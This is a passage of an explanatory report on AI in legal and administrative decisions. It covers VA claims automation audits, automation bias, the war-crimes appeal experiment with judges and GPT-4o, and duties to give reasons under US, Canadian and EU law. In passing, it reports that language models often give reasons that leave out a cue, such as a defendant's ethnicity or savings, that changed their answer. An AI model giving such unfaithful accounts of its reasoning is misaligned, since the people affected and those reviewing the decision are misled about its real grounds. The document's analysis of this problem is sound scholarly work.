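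The man's own lawyer does not suspect a chatbot, though readers in 2026 probably will. He told Mach that the tribunal had received a large volume of case law and had probably misunderstood it through carelessness. The board that runs the tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI in writing decisions. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings, so the case shows only that a person can sign reasons that rest on an invented quotation.

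### Summary sheets and missing evidence in veterans' claims

The best official records of this problem come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has automated parts of its benefits work since 2020. The software extracts data from documents and applies fixed rules, and nothing in the records indicates that a language model was at fault. The records are useful because auditors reviewed the original evidence.

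In December 2021 the VA began a project on claims from veterans whose high blood pressure had worsened. Software copied blood pressure readings and medication from treatment records onto a summary sheet, and a human then rated the claim. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), by the VA Office of Inspector General, examined the project. According to OrangeSlices AI, the auditors drew two samples of 30 claims and found sheets with missing or wrong readings and missing medication. Some sheets did not show where or when a nurse had taken a reading, although a high reading from an emergency room means less than one from a routine visit.

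The VA Office of Inspector General found problems in 16 of the claims it reviewed, or 27%. Human raters worked on these claims and could have opened the treatment records. The sample is small and the project was new, so the figure may not describe the VA's later systems. Still, a rater who is given a tidy sheet of readings has little reason to look for others.

A later audit, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), examined automated decisions on benefits for the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software can read the documents, grant the benefit and write the letter with no human involved. It passes claims it cannot grant to staff. The audit estimates that the system made 8,100 decisions between September 2023 and August 2024, and that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters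 had a legal or procedural deficiency.

That proportion is very high, but the available evidence supported granting most of the 8,000 claims. The auditors estimated that at least 2%, or around 160, led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. Some of the other deficiencies were matters of form, such as a badly laid out code sheet. In more serious cases, the reasons summarised the evidence incompletely or left out findings in the claimant's favour.

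US law requires the VA to state its favourable findings, and those findings normally bind its officials if they look at the claim again. If the letter granting a widow's claim doesn't record that the veteran's illness began in service, she may have to prove it again, though she may not care about the omission when she has just won.

When VA staff decide a claim, quality reviewers use a checklist to check whether the decision fully summarizes the evidence and whether the outcome is appropriate. The checklist for automated claims mainly covers whether the software extracted the data correctly and followed its own rules, so a letter could pass review while missing something the law requires. The auditors found similar errors when they looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

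A third set of VA figures is weaker evidence. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* carries an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence for claims in the 2021 financial year and over 329,000 in 2026. During those years it expanded a tool that gathers records and summarises medical evidence. The VA denies that the tool causes errors, and the totals can't prove that it does, because they would also rise if more veterans filed claims or asked for a review.

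### Why a reviewer may miss the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Even a diligent official can show it. If the last 30 summaries she checked were accurate, she has good reason to expect the next one to be accurate too, and other claimants are waiting. She is most likely to stop checking when the tool is good, because she then rarely finds an error.

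The Home Office looked for over-reliance by asking users, and none of the 11 interviewees thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because the official in Ms Haddad's case would have said the same. As far as the official knew, she had considered the claimant's own words and a clinic's letter.

Asking the person who signs to study the draft reasons more carefully may not help. In the study by Raina and colleagues, the law students' marks would not have helped a supervisor decide which drafts to send back, although nobody had asked the students to look for errors. Dodge and colleagues also found that some kinds of explanation raised people's confidence in a system. Neither study measured how often officials handling real cases overlook a gap in a summary.

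Review has caught errors in several of the cases above. The Home Office's specialists found defects in 9% of the summaries. The VA's auditors found missing blood pressure readings, and Canada's Federal Court noticed that a quotation did not exist. KSL reports that the VA rejected most of the claims filed by Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine. After his lawyer asked for a higher-level review, the VA admitted errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually received compensation for some of the rejected claims.

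These reviewers checked the sources as well as the decision, and checking was their main task. The official who signs may not look at the sources, and may check the decision only as the last step before closing a case. The specialists had to decide whether a summary was accurate, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a woman is telling the truth. Even so, the 9% includes only the defects they noticed, and they may have missed some omissions.

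The Home Office could measure how often ordinary decision-makers catch defects in the summaries. It could put the defective summaries into practice files, mix them with sound ones, and give them to officials who believe they are doing routine work. A comparison group would decide the same files from the transcripts, which would show how many facts officials miss without the tool. No real claimant would be at risk.

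Such a test would need a fair number of defective summaries. If the pilot's 334 logged cases were all those whose summaries had passed the check, the specialists would have removed about 33 summaries. If 33 officials each saw one of these and caught 60% of the defects, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a mediocre check from a good one. About 90 defective summaries would reduce it to 10 points.

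### What happens to 1,000 summaries

Some invented figures show what a human check achieves. An agency produces 1,000 summaries, of which 80 are defective. Its officials review all of them and catch 60% of the defects:

80 × 0.60 = 48 caught

80 − 48 = 32 missed

So 32 people (3.2% of all cases) receive a decision that rests on a false premise, even though a human reviewed and signed each one. The review is still well worth having, since without it the number would be 80.

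The average catch rate also doesn't show that officials catch some kinds of defect more often than others. Suppose that half of the 80 summaries contain a visible mistake, such as the wrong nationality, the other half leave something out, and that officials catch 95% of the visible mistakes but only 25% of the omissions.

| Defect | Summaries | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mistake | 40 | 38 | 2 |
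| Omission | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 48 | 32 |

The overall catch rate is still 60%, but 30 of the 32 errors that get through are now omissions like the missing date. The agency might look at the many wrong nationalities its staff have corrected and conclude that the check works.

A second reviewer helps less than one would expect, because most of the errors that reach her are omissions. If she catches omissions at the same 25% rate, about 23 of the 32 errors remain, compared with 13 if she also caught 60% of all the errors she received. If she works only from the summary, she may catch none of the omissions.

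A false premise doesn't always change the result. If the missing fact would have changed it in one case out of four, 8 of the 32 people get the wrong outcome. The other 24 get the right outcome for a bad reason, rather like many of the families in the VA audit.

At the Home Office's rate of 23 minutes per case, the agency would save about 383 hours on the 1,000 cases. It could use some of that time to reread transcripts, though reading every one in full would take all the time saved. Improving the summaries may be the better option. If only 20 summaries were defective, and officials came to trust them so much that they caught just 30% of the defective ones, 14 errors would get through, fewer than half as many as before.

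An agency should also count the mistakes its officials make without any tool. If they overlooked an important fact in 50 of every 1,000 transcripts, a system that let 32 errors through would be an improvement, provided the summaries did not add to the errors officials already make. If they overlooked one in only 10 of every 1,000, the tool would save 23 minutes a case but make decisions worse.

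## Do human judges' reasons conceal their grounds too?

People can also give misleading reasons. Many lawyers believe that judges have always decided first and justified the decision afterwards. If they are right, a court may lose little by leaving the justification to AI.

### Hunches and justifications

This belief goes back to the legal realists, a group of mainly American judges and scholars of the early twentieth century. They argued that a judge usually reacts to the facts, forms a sense of what would be fair, and then looks for rules that support it. One of them, the American judge Joseph Hutcheson, called the first reaction a hunch. *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, explains that Hutcheson saw the written opinion as an "apologia", a defence of a decision already made. An experienced judge's hunch may draw on hundreds of similar cases, so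 the realists' view does not imply that judges decide on a whim.

The usual reply is that judges' written reasons may well conceal how they reached a decision, but that this doesn't matter because a judgment is a public argument for the outcome. Mathematicians likewise check a theorem's proof without asking how its author first guessed the theorem. On this view, a court has given the losing party what it owed her if its reasons are legally adequate, the facts and law in them are correct, and the conclusion follows, even if the reasons aren't faithful to how the judge decided.

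The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because two good lawyers can write respectable judgments for opposite sides of a hard appeal, whereas nobody can both prove and disprove a theorem. A sound argument for one result therefore doesn't show why the judge chose that result.

### Do judges owe candour?

Candour, in this debate, means that a judge is honest about her grounds. The main argument for it is that it limits judges' power. A rule against considering a defendant's nationality does not restrain a judge who may consider it and then give other reasons. Insincere reasons also mislead people who rely on them. The losing party appeals on a point that did not affect the decision, and lower courts follow a rule that the judge would have dropped if it had led to a result she did not want.

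There are respectable arguments against requiring judges to disclose their real grounds. Three judges who agree on a result for different reasons may need a text that all of them can sign. Courts also depend on public trust, and Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, observe that judges have to project a certain image to keep it. And a judge can't disclose an influence she is unaware of. A more modest duty not to write reasons she doesn't believe would survive all three objections, but it wouldn't catch a judge who sincerely but wrongly thinks that a defendant's remorse had no effect on her.

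Sometimes judges leave out a ground because of the rules for writing judgments. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small number of official Guiding Cases. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 Chinese judges a criminal appeal and varied the earlier decision in the file. The conviction was reversed by 60% of the judges whose precedent strongly favoured the defendant, compared with 14% and 18% of those given two weaker precedents. Only 29% of all the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. They had no reason to be ashamed of following it, but Chinese judgments do not normally mention such precedents.

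### A war-crimes appeal before federal judges

In the best-known test of the realists' claim, Spamann and Klöhn gave the same appeal to 32 US federal judges (*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, 2016; their 2024 paper on the same experiment counts 31). The judges had up to 55 minutes to read the file on a tablet, decide and write brief reasons. The defendant was a general who had sent weapons, fuel and officers to an armed group in the Bosnian war, knowing that it was killing civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The appeal depended on whether that offence requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not directed at them in this way.

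Each judge received a case with one of two defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the bloodshed and had joined a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, led a nationalist party and had told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". Neither man's attitude is relevant to whether he was guilty.

The researchers also varied the precedent. One earlier decision had required specific direction for aiding and abetting, which helped the defence. The other had rejected that requirement, which helped the prosecution. Neither precedent was decisive, and a judge could find proper grounds for not following it. Law professors surveyed for the study predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

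The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) lists every judge's decision, which gives these numbers of convictions upheld:

| Defendant | Precedent helps the defence | Precedent helps the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The professors were wrong. The precedent made no detectable difference, but the two defendants' rates differed by about 45 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

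The written reasons give the opposite impression. Twenty judges discussed the precedent, but only one judge mentioned the defendant's character. That judge upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

According to the appendix, ten of the 20 judges followed the precedent, and the other ten read it narrowly or found a way around it. In Vuković's case, ten of the 11 judges who discussed the precedent ruled against him, whichever precedent they had. In Horvat's case, only five of nine ruled against him. The numbers are small, but they fit the realists' picture of a judge who reaches a result and then finds that the precedent either supports it or doesn't apply.

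The effect appears only in the comparison between groups of judges, not in any single judgment. One judge, for example, dismissed the defence's precedent as a passing remark, which is a perfectly good legal argument. Even with the comparison, nobody can tell which judges would have decided differently for the other defendant, because each judge saw only one.

### How far the result reaches

Three judges recorded a reversal but wrote reasons for upholding the conviction, probably because they pressed the wrong button. Correcting those entries gives 9 of 17 for Horvat and 14 of 15 for Vuković, which narrows the gap to 40 percentage points. Chance would still produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

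A bigger difficulty is that Horvat and Vuković differ in several ways at once. Vuković is a Serb, shows no remorse, and supported a siege of Sarajevo that many American judges would remember from the news, while Horvat's allies shelled the less famous city of Mostar. So the judges may have reacted to nationality, to attitude or to what they already knew about the war. A sample of 32 judges is also too small to rule out the precedent having an effect of 30 points in either direction.

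Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues later extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, counting American and Chinese judges from the earlier studies. They added a stronger precedent and asked each judge to set a prison term after seeing an example of 10, 25 or 40 years. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and the estimated effects of the defendant's character and the example sentence were both larger.

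Other cases gave different results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and only weak evidence that the law did. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* tested 253 sitting judges who disagreed about issues such as climate change and marijuana. They still converged on cases that divided the public, according to the study as quoted in Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*. Judges' reasons therefore can't be assumed always to conceal their real grounds. The war-crimes appeal involved both an unusually hateful defendant and an unsettled rule, and influences outside the law probably affect judges most when the law is unclear.

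### The same appeal before a language model

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the reverse of what had happened with the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a human judge, without success.

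*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) had reported that 91 students at elite American law schools decided much as the model did, following the precedent rather than their sympathies. Posner and Saran describe the model as following the law more accurately than the judges, but ask whether that made it a better judge or a worse one. Even the description "more accurately" is open to dispute, because both precedents were weak and a lawyer who declined to follow them was not necessarily making a mistake.

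Later studies found similar results. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a further experiment on which state's law governs a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, whereas the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored what would be just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Prompts about sympathy for a party made the models somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than the humans. All three models have successors, which may behave differently.

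This counts in the machine's favour. If Vuković had to choose who should hear his appeal, he might sensibly pick GPT-4o. But the experiment tested only one irrelevant feature, and it was a conspicuous one that any reader of a criminal law textbook would know to ignore. In JudiFair, a defendant's savings or ethnicity changed the sentences that several other models gave, and language models often give reasons that omit a cue that changed their answer. Posner himself told his audience that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

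The comparison is also between a human judge and a machine judge, but courts mostly use AI as an assistant. Suppose a judge dislikes Vuković, decides to uphold his conviction, and asks a model to draft the reasons. The model's indifference to character doesn't help Vuković, because the judge made the decision. The model will write about specific direction because its training data contains many judgments that do, and the draft will hide the judge's dislike at least as well as she could have herself.

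### Writing one's own reasons

Judges are supposed to be restrained by the effort of writing and, according to *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025), by the prospect of having to answer for what they wrote. Later experiments by Katz and Zamir give this some support, because having to give reasons affected humans' decisions but barely affected the models'. Asking a model to justify its answer therefore doesn't seem to discipline it as it may discipline a person.

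Having to write reasons is clearly not a strong check. The war-crimes judges all knew they would have to write them, and Vuković still fared far worse than Horvat. A judge who delegates the writing gives up a modest safeguard. How much that matters depends on how often the writing would have changed her mind, which nobody has measured for judges who use AI drafts.

Responsibility is harder to measure. A judge who has written in her own words that knowing help is enough for guilt can expect lawyers to quote it to her in the next case, and if she departs from it, she has to explain why or look foolish. She may feel less bound by a sentence that a tool supplied, even though she signed it. LegalTech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (2026) quotes a US appeals court's warning that the public must not come to think that federal judges "outsource our judgment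 to AI tools". For cases that could go either way, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### One model, many cases

Human judges have different prejudices, while courts that buy the same model get the same one. Suppose 20 judges decide 50 cases each, and two of them have a hidden prejudice that changes 5% of their outcomes:

2 × 50 × 0.05 = 5 wrong outcomes in 1,000 cases

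If all 20 judges rely on a single model with that prejudice, the figure is ten times as high:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 wrong outcomes

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the court might have bought a model without the prejudice. If one model in ten has it, as one judge in ten does, courts average 5 wrong outcomes of this kind either way. But with models, nine courts in ten would have none and the tenth would have 50.

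Models differ a great deal in their leanings. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and he can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving business advice, not judgments, but a court that chose between these two products could be deciding many cases by that choice without knowing it.

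Uniform error is also harder to notice from inside the court. When two judges treat similar defendants differently, lawyers complain and an appeal court may step in. If every judge gets the same slanted draft, the slant looks like settled practice. But a shared fault is easier to detect statistically than two judges' prejudices, and one correction can remove it everywhere.

### Running the case again

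A model's greatest advantage over a human judge is that someone can rerun the disputed case with details changed. A federal judge who has convicted Vuković can't forget him and hear the same appeal with Horvat as the defendant, so the researchers had to compare groups of judges. With a model, they could also change the defendant's nationality and his remorse separately.

That advantage depends on how the court used the model. If the model recommended the outcome, the test examines something that may have influenced the decision. If the judge decided and the model only wrote the reasons, as in Rotterdam, a rerun shows how the draft would have changed but reveals nothing more about the judge's own grounds. The tester also needs the same version of the model, the court's instructions to it and the full file, none of which a losing party normally has.

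### If reasons are only justifications

If the reply to the realists is right and a judgment is only a public argument, it matters much less who wrote it. A court could properly issue a model's draft if the judge had checked every fact and authority and was prepared to defend the result. Ms Bakker would also have little to complain about, since the accurate doctor's note and the rule on stairs fully justified refusing her grant.

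But either outcome of the war-crimes appeal could be justified. Some judges wrote competent reasons for acquitting, and others for upholding the conviction. Something beyond the public argument therefore settled which result a defendant got, and the defendant's character evidently played a part. Similarly, if the reasons given for a 60-month sentence would fit 56 months just as well, they don't explain the choice of 60.

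Even someone who cares only about justification should object to this, because a legal reason applies to all similar cases. A judge who writes that knowing help is enough to convict Vuković has to say the same about Horvat. If a court accepts that argument against Serbs but rejects it against Croats, it isn't applying the argument as a rule, so the argument doesn't justify what the court does. This objection doesn't depend on knowing what the judges were thinking.

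Some grounds are also unlawful in themselves. If a judge upholds a conviction because the defendant is a Serb, she wrongs him even if another judge could have upheld it properly, and many legal systems have rules against such pretexts. He has lost the chance to have the open question weighed without regard to his nationality. The next Serbian defendant before her will face the same prejudice, perhaps in a case where the proper arguments favour him. If Vuković's lawyer read only his client's judgment, he would find a respectable discussion of specific direction. He would have to read Horvat's judgment as well to suspect that nationality had affected the decision.

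## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

Whether the law entitles Vuković to more than a respectable discussion of specific direction depends on what it requires of reasons. A rule can require only that reasons be given, or also that they address the main arguments, be correct, or report the actual grounds of the decision. For court judgments, European law mostly requires only that reasons address the main arguments. Some of the rules for public agencies and automated decisions require more.

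### The European duty on courts

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice have both held that a fair trial includes a reasoned judgment, although neither article mentions reasons. Hendrickx calls the duty to give reasons a formal one, because a court can fulfil it with reasons that are wrong.

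The reasons must answer any argument that could decide the case. Hendrickx cites *Grădinar v. Moldova* (2008) for the rule that a court must address evidence crucial to a conviction, and *Hirvisaari v. Finland* (2001), a pension dispute, for the rule that reasons may not contradict themselves on their face. Much else depends on the case. An appeal court may sometimes adopt the lower court's reasons as its own, and even a jury verdict without reasons can be fair if the accused can understand it from the rest of the trial.

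A substantive duty demands a more thorough justification, and Hendrickx gives Brazil and Mexico as examples. Brazil's code of civil procedure treats a judgment as unreasoned if its grounds could equally well justify any other decision. This should catch boilerplate, including generic AI drafts. But a good language model can tailor a draft to the case file, so even Brazil's rule doesn't guarantee that the reasons are faithful.

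The European duty to give reasons comes closest to requiring faithful reasons in *Helle v. Finland* (1997). The European Court of Human Rights accepted that an appeal court may give brief reasons, provided it has in fact addressed the essential issues. A judge who signed an AI draft without reading the file would fail that test, but this would be hard to prove because the text of a judgment is usually the only evidence of what the judge addressed.

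Vuković could also rely on Article 6's requirement of an impartial tribunal and on Article 14 of the Convention, which forbids discrimination. If he could prove that the judges upheld his conviction because he is a Serb, he should win, however good the reasons they gave. But he would need evidence from outside the judgment.

### Holding an agency to its stated grounds

Hendrickx writes that judges in common-law countries have no general duty to give reasons. But courts in those countries can be demanding about the reasons public agencies give. The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company's managers had bought shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The commission believed that earlier court decisions on managers'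 duties required this.

The Supreme Court found that those decisions were too narrow to support the order. The commission's lawyers also defended the order with a different argument, based on the commission's experience of such reorganisations, but the court refused to consider it because the commission had not relied on that argument when making the order. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it.

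The commission then decided the matter again, reached the same result and this time gave its own experience as the reason. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. Under *Chenery*, lawyers cannot replace an agency's reasons in court, but the agency can decide again and give new ones. An agency using a language model could write the new reasons in minutes.

The rule can even help to keep a ground hidden. If a court reviews Ms Bakker's refusal on the stated ground, it will look at the doctor's note and the rule about stairs, find both in order and uphold the decision without anyone having to mention the fraud flag.

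American appeal courts are more lenient with lower courts than with agencies, as the Supreme Court noted in *Chenery*. They can generally uphold a lower court's judgment on any ground that the record supports, even if the lower court relied on a bad one. A sound result may therefore survive on appeal even if the judge's AI draft gave a poor reason for it.

### Reasons that an official made up

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a clear example of a court rejecting reasons because they were not the real ones. The US Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

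The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before the Secretary could support including the question, but sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the only reason he had given appeared to be contrived. The result was defensible and the stated reason was lawful, but the explanation was not faithful to his actual reasons.

The challengers had unusually good evidence. The record had grown by more than 12,000 pages, including emails between officials. The court said that an official may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one, and that judges normally need a strong showing of bad faith before they examine an official's thinking. A tenant or benefit claimant will rarely have such evidence. If the agency drafted its letter with a language model, the best equivalent might be the saved prompt. A prompt asking for grounds to refuse would damage the agency's case, especially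 if the file showed that the official had already refused because of a fraud flag.

It is less clear how the ruling would apply to an unverbalised bias. Suppose a claimant's surname leads a model to recommend refusing her, but the model gives her income as the reason and the official believes it. The stated reason is still a false account of what drove the recommendation, but nobody contrived it. The official in the Supreme Court case evidently knew that the stated reason was not the real one, so a lawyer would have to persuade a court to extend the principle to an official misled by a tool.

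### Canada's review of the reasoning

The Supreme Court of Canada examined an official's reasons more closely in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The registrar cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. Vavilov had argued that the exception covered only parents with diplomatic privileges. The court found the decision unreasonable because the registrar, who relied on an analyst's report, did not deal properly with his argument.

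Under *Vavilov*, judges start with the official's reasons and ask whether they are coherent and whether the facts and the law can support them. The official must have justified the result themselves, and the court may not supply a better argument. The official must also address the person's central points and explain more when the consequences are more severe. A decision is also unreasonable if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence or failed to take it into account.

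This rule would help someone in Ms Haddad's position. The refusal she received was coherent and supported by the summary, but page 9 of the transcript contradicts it on the central point. Judges compare the reasons with the evidence in the record, so they can find what a summary omitted if the record includes the full transcript. Dr Adé would have a simpler argument, because the duties in her refusal letter appeared nowhere in her application.

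A hidden ground is harder to reach in this way. The table shows how each rule would probably apply to Ms Bakker's two letters if it governed her city's decision.

| Rule | Letter based on another Bakker's medical note | Letter that hides the fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| European duty to give reasons | Inadequate only if she raised the mistake and got no answer | Adequate |
| *Chenery* | Fails, and the city cannot offer a new ground in court | Stands |
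| *Department of Commerce* | Not contrived, because the official believed the note | Fails if she can prove that the stairs were a pretext |
| *Vavilov* | Fails once she shows the note is not hers | Stands unless the record reveals the flag |

All of these rules except the one about contrived reasons can help her challenge a mistake that is visible in the written reasons, at least if she points it out in time. Only the rule about contrived reasons addresses a false account of why the official decided, and under that rule she has to find the evidence herself.

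### A refusal over ten euros a month

European data-protection law has a stricter rule on explanations, but it applies to fewer decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person affected consents. Article 15 gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

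The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, which showed very good credit.

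So the explanation contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK a fuller explanation. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided the agency had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new. She went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what a meaningful explanation must contain.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the score she had received, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the actual calculation. A convincing description of a different calculation should not satisfy this requirement, even if it approximates the real one but gives the wrong reasons.

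The explanation must also be concise and understandable. Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. She has to be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The complexity of the agency's system does not excuse it from this duty.

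One acceptable form of explanation could be to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which means reporting a counterfactual test to the person it concerns. An invented example is "With the same income but an address in another district, you would have passed." CK could work out what to challenge far more easily from a sentence like this than from a list of weights.

An expert appointed in Vienna had proposed a way for CK to check whether the explanation was true. The agency would have given her the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals behind those values. It would also have listed other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could apply the stated rule to other people and see whether it reproduced their scores.

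The Court of Justice did not prescribe this particular set of information. If the agency believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep its rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to have an independent body examine the secret formula behind his score. But if the authority or court withholds the formula, CK has to rely on that body's check.

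### When a human signs the decision

The right to this explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, but courts mostly use tools that assist a judge. A judge who considers a risk score before passing sentence has not made a solely automated decision. The defendant can therefore have a weaker right to an explanation of his score than CK had over a phone contract.

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the agency only produces the score. European data-protection authorities also require human involvement to be meaningful, meaning that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. If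 officials almost never depart from a tool's recommendation, a claimant could argue that the tool is in effect deciding.

She would have trouble proving that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation, because she has to show how heavily the official relied on the tool, which is one of the things she wanted to learn from the explanation. This is harder to prove with Dutch probation scores, because an officer assessed the score before advising the judge, and both the officer and the judge can say that they exercised their own judgment.

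A separate EU directive governs how police, prosecutors and courts process personal data for criminal justice. The right of access it grants does not include information about the logic of an automated decision.

Even where the GDPR right applies, it concerns the system's logic and doesn't oblige a judge to say whether the output changed her mind. The right also belongs only to the person whose data the system processed, although a judgment may affect how courts treat many other people. Some scholars therefore want to extend the judge's duty to give reasons.

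### The explanation right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI tool. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

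Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses. These include AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The list also covers tools for assessing eligibility for public benefits, examining asylum and visa applications, and, in some cases, predicting reoffending. The category for courts excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

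This right could expose some of what the GDPR leaves out. If Ms Bakker's city had used a system on the list to produce its fraud flag, an honest account of the system's role would have to mention the flag. But Article 86 does not explicitly require the explanation to be accurate. The natural solution would be to read Article 86 like the GDPR and require an account of what the organisation actually did. Lawyers also disagree about how much the explanation must reveal about the system's data and design.

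There are several ways for a tool to escape the right:

- The list covers systems *intended* for judicial use. A judge who puts a question to an ordinary chatbot, as the Dutch judge did about solar panels, may be using a product whose maker never intended it for courts.
- A provider can classify a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already completed. The maker of a drafting tool like Rotterdam's could argue that it only words a decision the judges have made. This exception is not available for systems that profile people.
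- Other EU or national law may restrict the right. It also does not apply where EU law already provides an equivalent one.

A second rule in the Act, Article 50, will probably do little for judgments. It requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A court that issues a judgment signed by a judge can easily claim to meet both conditions, even if the reviewer did little more than check the spelling. The Act does not say how thorough the review must be.

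### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed much of the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Omnibus delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in a later chapter and keeps the general starting date.

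| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, disclosure of published AI text | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and duties for high-risk uses on the list, including courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Final date for compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

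It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The right covers a "high-risk AI system" on the list, but the rule that makes listed systems high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. An organisation could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. A claimant could reply that legislators did not change Article 86 when they changed the dates of the provisions around it, and that the list is enough to identify the systems they meant. This reply is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

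The Omnibus also delays duties that would make the right to an explanation useful. From December 2027, users of listed systems will have to tell people that a system helped make a decision about them. Until then, this duty does not apply, so someone may have a right to an explanation without knowing that a tool was used. The delay also affects the rules on keeping logs and on human oversight. Without a log, even a willing agency may be unable to reconstruct the system's role.

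If a provider put a type of system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only once the design changes significantly. Users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A court that bought a tool in 2027 and never changed it might therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

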